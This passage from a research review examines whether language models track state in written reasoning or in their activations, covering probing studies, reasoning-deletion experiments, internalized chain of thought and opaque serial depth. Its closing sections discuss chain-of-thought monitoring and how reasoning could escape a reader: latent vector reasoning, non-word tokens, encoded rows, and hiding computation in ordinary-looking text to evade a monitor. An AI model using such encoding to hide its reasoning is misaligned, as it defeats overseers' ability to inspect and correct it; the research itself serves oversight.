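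That edit came after the model had written its plan, and the plan stayed in the text. The result shows that the command follows the plan, but the lock values may well have shaped the plan.

### Asking the agent about the lock

An agent that issues commands without reasoning leaves no explanation to read, but researchers can ask it directly whether a file is locked. Mouseli and Moayedi did this and compared the probabilities the model gave to "locked" and "unlocked".

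They scored the answers by AUROC, which Cox and colleagues call AUC. Here it measures how well the answers separate locked files from unlocked ones. Guessing scores 0.5, and a lower score means the answers tend to be reversed.

| Model | Reasoning before the question | Last written value still current | Last written value outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.99 | 0.77 |
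| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 0.89 | 0.56 |

A value is outdated here if an odd number of toggles has followed it. Qwen3-8B scores 0.28, worse than guessing, because it tends to repeat the old value. Its own reasoning corrects much of this. Reasoning doesn't improve Qwen3.5-9B's answers about outdated values, though it greatly reduces unsafe commands.

Probing the activations didn't uncover a more accurate record. Probes on Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 to 0.97 on current values and 0.47 to 0.69 on outdated ones, depending on the file and layer. In a separate comparison over all cases, probes were about as accurate (79%) as a simple classifier that used only the words in the transcript (77%), while a program that replayed the events was always right.

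Even a correct answer may be of little help in predicting the next command. Mouseli and Moayedi ran the same history followed by either the question or a request for a command, and patched in activations from a copy of the history with the opposite lock. In Qwen3-8B's middle layers, patching the later part of the history recovered up to 57% of the effect on the command but at most 19% of the effect on the answer. Most of the effect on the answer came from the question's tokens. The model seems to look up the lock when asked about it, by a route it doesn't use for commands.

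### When the agent can no longer read its history

Mouseli and Moayedi worked with four files and at most sixteen turns. All their models came from one developer, and the largest had 14 billion parameters, though generating reasoning helped at every size from 0.6 billion up. They also didn't hold computation fixed when comparing results with and without reasoning.

The most important limit is that the prompt always contained the full record of events, so the agent could work out again anything in its old notes. The history of a long job can exceed an agent's context window, so developers delete or summarise old material, and a note may then be the only remaining source.

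Many of these studies delete only the old reasoning, which leaves the agent much as it was in the lock task. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight open models that completed multi-turn tasks by calling tools. Qwen3-8B solved 34.4% of tasks with its old reasoning and 34.9% without it, though it sometimes had to redo work and in one task made 410 calls instead of 6. But deleting the old reasoning cut Baichuan-M2-32B's success rate from 51.8% to 0.5%.

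Baichuan lost half its tasks even though the facts were still in the prompt, so forgetting them is an unlikely cause. Li and colleagues think the old reasoning keeps such a model on track. Baichuan might also have been copying the form of a history without reasoning, as Qwen3-8B did in the plain-text version of the lock task.

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that keeping old reasoning did help Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark, by about 3–5%. Their results also shifted by up to 3% between random seeds and by 6–8% depending on how the history was formatted, so a disagreement of this size isn't very surprising. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports that in goal-directed conversations, keeping earlier reasoning lowered the average result in three of four settings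 and raised it in the fourth.

In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing case. They ran two coding agents on 100 real software problems and deleted different parts of each turn once it was more than two turns old.

| Deleted from old turns | Solved by Mini-SWE-agent | Solved by Trae agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.6 | 74.6 |
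| Reasoning | 74 | 72 |
| Tool outputs | 69 | 70 |
| Reasoning, commands and tool outputs | 59 | 43 |

Deleting only the reasoning or only the outputs caused small losses. If these losses added up, deleting everything would have lost about 2 and 7 tasks, but it lost 14 and 32. This would be expected if reasoning and outputs can substitute for each other, so that old notes matter once the observations are gone. However, deleting everything also removed the agents' commands, so some of the loss may have come from them not knowing what they had already tried.

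These agents could also recover lost information by rereading the files. Deleting Trae agent's old outputs raised its rate of repeated reading to 4.6 times normal and its median run length by 73%. Deleting everything raised the rate to 7.5 times normal and the median run length to the 200-turn limit.

In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) kept all of a coding agent's reasoning and commands but hid tool outputs more than ten turns old. In four of five model configurations, the share of problems solved didn't change significantly. In the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, it fell from 40.4% to 36.4%, and to 31.4% when old turns were replaced with a summary instead. The old reasoning may have made up for the missing outputs, but the researchers didn't test removing the reasoning as well.

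*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence by comparing where agents' conclusions were stored. When a plan or conclusion existed only in an agent's reasoning, the agent later had to rederive it, reason further or replan in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% when the conclusion had also gone into code, a file or a tool's output. Harder tasks might produce both more unsaved conclusions and more replanning, which would widen this gap. Within the same task, the gap was smaller, at 19.8 points.

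Wang and colleagues also edited the reasoning at fixed points. Keeping only the latest piece preserved the full score of 0.872, while deleting only the latest piece lowered it to 0.760. This resembles the cups example, where the latest row is enough. Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing its reasoning made no difference.

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) made the model depend entirely on its notes. After every turn, the model updated a written summary of what it believed, then chose its next action from that summary without seeing the history. The paper tested this on Wordle, the number-guessing game Mastermind, and three less structured tasks. Depending on the task, success was up to 58% lower for DeepSeek R1 and up to 17% lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro than when the models had the full history.

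Much of the loss came from facts that the model left out of a summary or got wrong, because these errors carried over into every later summary. A contradictory observation could prompt a correction, but by then the agent had wasted turns. Models with the full history often rebuilt their beliefs from scratch, which protected them from old mistakes. Training that rewarded summaries from which a model could reconstruct past information cut the gap from 21% to 8% on a collaborative coding task.

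The secret word in Wordle never changes, so a summary of the clues can be wrong or incomplete but can't go out of date. In the lock task the values do change, but the agent can always read back to the starting value. Nobody seems to have combined the two tasks by hiding old messages while the locks keep toggling. Fresh reasoning alone couldn't solve that problem, because the agent can't work out a lock's current value from a list of toggles without knowing an earlier value. It would need either a correct note of that earlier value or a turn to check the file.

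## What tracking remains inside the model

A model that writes the row of cups after every swap may do very little or a lot of tracking in its activations. It might compute only the next row, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, or work a few rows ahead of the text. Or it might follow the whole list of swaps and keep a full record internally, in which case the written rows would duplicate that record.

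To tell these apart, an experimenter could train probes on the activations at the latest written row, then replace that row with an incorrect one and let the model continue.

| Silent tracking | Rows a probe can read at the latest written row | After the row is falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Next transition only | The next row | The true rows are lost |
| A few rows ahead | The next few rows | The true rows stay readable for a few steps |
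| A full record | Every later row, including the last | The true rows stay readable to the end |

A record can be readable without affecting anything, so the experimenter would also have to alter it in the activations and see whether the later rows change.

Models differ in how much state they track internally. Zhang and colleagues could read three states ahead in a model they had trained on chains with missing states. The agent in the file-lock task, by contrast, tended to repeat outdated lock values when it had to answer without reasoning, which a model with a full and current internal record would not do.

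Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used a probe to look for the final answer in the activations of models that were still reasoning. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on the test tasks. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Just after either model had counted the next-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability was 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the Qwen2.5 model. A model working one digit ahead would have had the answer before counting the last digit.

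On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe found some sign of the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. Those early guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, so they probably reflect a rough impression rather than a finished calculation. The parity result favours the first row of the table, but each probe covered 12 tasks and may have missed information that a more specialised one would find.

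*Ceiling of a Task* supports the same interpretation by cutting chains short. When models had only the opening part of a chain, their accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. Models with a complete internal record of the state changes could have answered even when the opening part did not state the answer.

### Objects in boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what pretrained models track without writing out intermediate steps. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, lists some changes and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Each change puts an object into a box, removes one, or moves one between boxes. Most of the results are for CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B.

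The model evidently assembled the contents of the box that the question asks about and had no comparable record of the other six. If it had updated a record of all seven boxes as it read, its activations at the end should show where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes on these activations to name the box that holds each object. For objects mentioned in the prompt, these probes stayed below 30% accuracy, where guessing gives about 12%. A second set, trained to tell only whether an object is in the box in question, reached nearly 90%, where guessing gives 50%.

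Tang and colleagues also looked for a running record before the last token. They checked the phrases that describe each change and could not decode the updated contents of the affected boxes there either.

Once the model knows which box matters, it seems to gather the relevant changes in parallel rather than apply them one after another in successive layers. If it applied them one after another, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. But probes for the earlier contents were most accurate at around the same layers as probes for the final contents, though less accurate overall.

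Li, Guo and Andreas found that models trained on permutations, by contrast, combined updates over successive layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording of the changes explains the difference. "Put the watch into Box 1" includes both the object and its new place, so a model can locate the watch from the last sentence about it. "Swap positions 2 and 5" doesn't identify the cups, and its effect depends on every earlier swap. A model can therefore track the boxes without a running state or the kind of serial work that the cups require.

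### Adding and removing an object

To find out how the model adds an object, Tang and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from an altered prompt. Four groups of heads mattered, and they work as a relay:

1. In early layers, heads at the box number in the original sentence link that box to the object beside it.
2. In middle layers, heads at the box number in the question look back to the earlier mention of the box and pick up the object's position in the text.
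3. Other middle-layer heads carry that position to the last token.
4. Late heads attend to that position and raise the score of the object there.

Earlier researchers had found the same relay for boxes whose contents never change. When a new object was put into a box, the model used many of the same heads for the last two stages but mostly different heads for the first two. In both cases, it passed the position along in the same part of the residual stream. So the model looks up an added object when the question comes, just as it does the original contents.

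The model handles removal less sensibly. A sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" raised the scores of most objects in the prompt but raised the jar's score less, so the jar fell behind the others. This happened even when the question was about a different box, so the model seems to treat the jar as removed from every box.

Probes found a signal for removal both at the word "jar" and at the box number. Tang and colleagues erased each signal in turn. The removed object reappeared in the answer when they erased the signal at "jar", but not when they erased the one at the box number. The model therefore relies on the signal at "jar". That signal can't record which box the jar has left, because the model reads "jar" before it reads the box number.

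In the original dataset every object appears only once, so crossing it off everywhere always gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations in which it doesn't:

| Situation | Wrongly dropped, CodeLlama-13B | Wrongly dropped, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill, and the prompt removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
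| The prompt removes the peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The two pills are the best test, because an instruction to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it is odd and might confuse a human reader too. Erasing the removal signal restored the missing object in 73% of CodeLlama's failures with the pills, but in only 24% of its failures with the peach. For the peach, the model also has to track which of the two instructions came later.

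Tang and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought helps with such tasks because it splits the list of changes into shorter stretches. The signal at the box number, which could have distinguished the two pills, weakens as the list grows. They didn't test this explanation on models that write. If they are right, writing down each state makes the model work out a box's contents while few changes have accumulated, as a question halfway through the story would, and the model wouldn't need to keep an unwritten record.

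### Taking the written steps away

Training can also move written steps back into the activations. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained models to write out their working, then deleted it a few tokens at a time from the left, training further after each deletion. By the end, the models answered questions without writing any working.

| Model and task | Typical length of working | With working | Trained without working | Working gradually removed |
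|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4 × 4 digits | 46 tokens | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 × 5 digits | 74 tokens | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 × 9 digits | 246 tokens | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, school mathematics | 24 tokens | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, school mathematics | 24 tokens | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, school mathematics | 24 tokens | 68% | 38% | 51% |

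The number of tokens doesn't determine how much written working a model can omit. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply almost perfectly without writing out 246 tokens of working, while Mistral, a far larger model, lost 17 points when it omitted about 24 tokens of working on school mathematics. Multiplication follows the same procedure every time, and its partial products don't depend on one another. Circuits of constant depth can multiply numbers of any length, so the theory of transformer depth doesn't imply that this working had to be written.

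GPT-2 Small still could not absorb all of its working for 11 × 11 digit multiplication. With part of the text removed, its accuracy stayed above 70% and it ran four times as fast as with the full text, but with all of it removed, its accuracy was zero. Training was also unstable. In one pair of 9 × 9 runs that differed only in their random seed, one model learned to do without the text and the other failed. Deleting the text from the right instead of the left worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the last steps are hard to absorb because they depend on all the others and few token positions are left to compute them in.

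Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined what replaces the text. They trained a two-layer transformer on 4 × 4 digits by Deng and colleagues' method. It got every product right, while the same model trained only on answers got fewer than 1% right, and so did a 12-layer one. Write the digits of the two numbers as $a_i$ and $b_j$, starting from the right. The sum behind the k-th digit of the answer is

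$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous digit. For 12 × 34, the sums are 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. Keeping the last digit of each and carrying the rest gives 408.

Probes could read these sums much more accurately from the model that had internalized its written working than from the one trained only on answers. The first layer computes products of single digits and stores them at various token positions, and the second layer retrieves the ones it needs for the next digit of the answer. For 12 × 34, the model's written working would have listed 48, 360 and 408. Its internal method uses single-digit products instead, so we shouldn't expect to find the deleted steps stored in the activations.

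Bai and colleagues also trained a model without written working, adding a penalty when a simple probe couldn't read the running sum. That model learned to multiply perfectly. Its two layers were enough to compute a useful intermediate value, but ordinary training had not led the model to one.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* shows the serial part of this more clearly. In its experiment, a four-layer model computes the parity of 16 hidden bits by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, for four rounds in all. Training began with all the intermediate results visible, then blanked out about half of the remaining ones at each of three later stages, until none were left. At each stage the model learned to do one more round internally, and it ended at 100% accuracy. By then, each layer attended to exactly the two values that the next result combines.

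A model doesn't always preserve intermediate states so neatly. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that the procedure can succeed even in single-layer transformers, which can't hold successive states in successive layers. When models with about the same number of parameters were compared on 25 updates, extra width helped more than extra depth. Those updates came from C₇ (addition modulo 7) and can be added in any order, so the result is weaker evidence about the cups, where order matters.

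Some successors to Deng and colleagues' method keep the loop but drop the words. Two of them, Coconut and CODI, feed the model's activations back in as if they were the next token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this as

$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where x is the question, F is the transformer, $h_t$ is its final vector and g either leaves that vector alone or applies a learned transformation. According to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), Liang and Pan found intermediate states encoded in such models on problems with fewer than three steps. That is a short chain, and it gives little assurance about chains of hundreds.

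### Opaque serial depth

How much serial work could a model do between one readable token and the next? Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose measuring this with circuits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. For a network f,

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

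where C ranges over circuits that compute f, with a number of gates polynomial in the number of parameters, and P ranges over paths through C. The size limit rules out a giant table of every possible input, which would be shallow but absurd.

The next step is to mark some points in the computation as readable, usually the input, the output and every written token. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth of any part of the computation between readable points.

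Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU.

| Part | Multiply | Add four numbers in pairs | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is at most 9. If the network ran ten times, the bound would still be 9 if it wrote each output as readable text before using it again, but 90 if it passed the raw number along instead.

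Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out such bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, with T for the length of the text in tokens:

| Model | Bound | At the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
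| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the bound for the smallest model. A released program computes bounds automatically, and its bounds are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand.

Changing the architecture raises the bound on tracking inside the model far more than lengthening the text does. In a recurrent network, the bound grows in proportion to the number of tokens, because each hidden state feeds the next. If a model reasons by feeding back activations that nobody can read, the bound for one pass is multiplied by the number of times it does so. A memory of unreadable activations that persists across conversations removes the bound altogether.

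### What a bound on depth leaves open

These figures limit what a model could do, but they don't show how much of that it does. When GPT-2 Small was trained only on answers, it got none of the 9-digit by 9-digit products right. After Deng and colleagues' training, it got 99% of them right without writing any working. Its architecture was the same in both cases, so the bound on its depth was too.

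The numbers also depend heavily on the accounting. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values and limit a circuit to 10²⁶ gates. For the same Gemma 3 1B, they get a bound of 1,954 instead of 4,490. Most of this comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Adding 1,152 numbers in pairs takes 11 rounds, and packing two 16-bit numbers into each 32-bit value saves one of them. In their count, each of the 22 layers that attend only to nearby text contributes 73, each of the four that attend to all of it contributes 79, and choosing the output token takes 32. For an ordinary transformer, the total is roughly

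$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the residual stream and S the length of the text.

Tracking cups needs much less depth than this. A rearrangement of five cups fits into 7 bits, so a single gate of this kind can combine two of them. Combining rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, could follow 32,768 swaps, one for every token the model can read, at a depth of 15. A depth bound in the thousands therefore can't show that a model has to write the rows down.

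Sheffield and colleagues are mainly concerned with what should count as readable. Their measure, which they call NLS depth, accepts a written token under three conditions:

- The model learned to produce such tokens by imitating text or other material that people understand.
- Later training has not added outputs with no such origin.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.

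A developer can check these conditions before training starts, using the model's design and training plan. But NLS depth doesn't depend on what the text ends up looking like, so it can stay constant while the text becomes useless to a reader. Reasoning that turns into gibberish during ordinary reinforcement learning still counts as readable, and training a model to skip written steps doesn't raise its NLS depth.

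By this measure, depth has grown slowly. In open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. If the computing power used in training keeps growing fivefold a year, and developers keep dividing it up as they have, depth would grow about 22% a year and double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, but a model as shallow as Gemma 3 1B that took 1,000 reasoning steps in its activations would reach nearly 2 million.

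Comparisons between ordinary models are less reliable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth score because each of its 61 layers twice runs a long series of normalisations, which adds 12,200 to the longest path. Each series works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly be used for hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the high score a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, whose recurrent layers also raise its depth.

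The written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear, but greater computational depth may have contributed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

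### Must long serial work appear in text?

Both measures grew out of an argument in Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, about overseeing AI systems by reading their reasoning:

1. Within one pass, a transformer's results move only from earlier layers to later ones.
2. Written tokens are the only way to carry a late result back to an early layer.
3. A long enough chain of serial steps must therefore pass through the text.
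4. Models learn to write from human language, so by default people can understand that text.
5. If the most dangerous actions take long serial reasoning, someone reading the text has a chance to notice them.

They distinguish this from a habit of thinking aloud, which further training could remove. They also concede that their argument guarantees only some of the reasoning appears in the text. The text could contain the harmless part while the model does the rest in its activations.

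The first three steps hold for an ordinary transformer, but it is hard to tell which tasks need a long chain. Composing 1,024 swaps in pairs takes only ten rounds instead of 1,024 serial steps, and ten rounds may fit within a model's layers. Most models write the rows because they have not learned to do without them, and Deng and colleagues' method shows that training can change this for some tasks without changing the architecture. The argument is stronger for repeated squaring modulo a large number, where nobody knows a comparable shortcut. It is unclear whether planning a cyberattack is more like squaring or swapping cups, and Korbak and colleagues themselves expect fewer tasks to need written reasoning as models do more in their activations.

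The second step fails entirely with latent reasoning. Coconut feeds results from late layers back to the first layer as vectors, so a model can run a long chain of reasoning without writing any words. Mozer and colleagues, who prefer built-in recurrence, expect a shift of this general kind to make models more powerful. Korbak and colleagues want developers to weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting such a design.

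The fourth step can fail even when every result passes through tokens. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in discrete tokens that are not words. These tokens carry results from the last layer to the first exactly as words do. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that if a chain lets a model do more than shallow computation can, its tokens must build on one another over a growing number of steps, but the proof doesn't require that anyone can read them.

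Suppose a model tracking the cups learned a fixed code in which it writes C B A D E when the row is A B C D E, and so on for all 120 rows. It could track the cups as well as before and would still use every row it wrote, but a reader who read the letters literally would usually be wrong about where the ball is. The reader could work out the code by following the swaps independently, but there is usually no true record of a model's plans to compare its writing against.

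So far, models seem to be poor at hiding reasoning they need to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite tests in which models mostly struggled to evade a monitor on tasks they could do well only with written reasoning. They also point to proofs that a transformer can, in principle, hide a computation in ordinary-looking text without detection, and they expect a model trained specifically to do this would eventually succeed.
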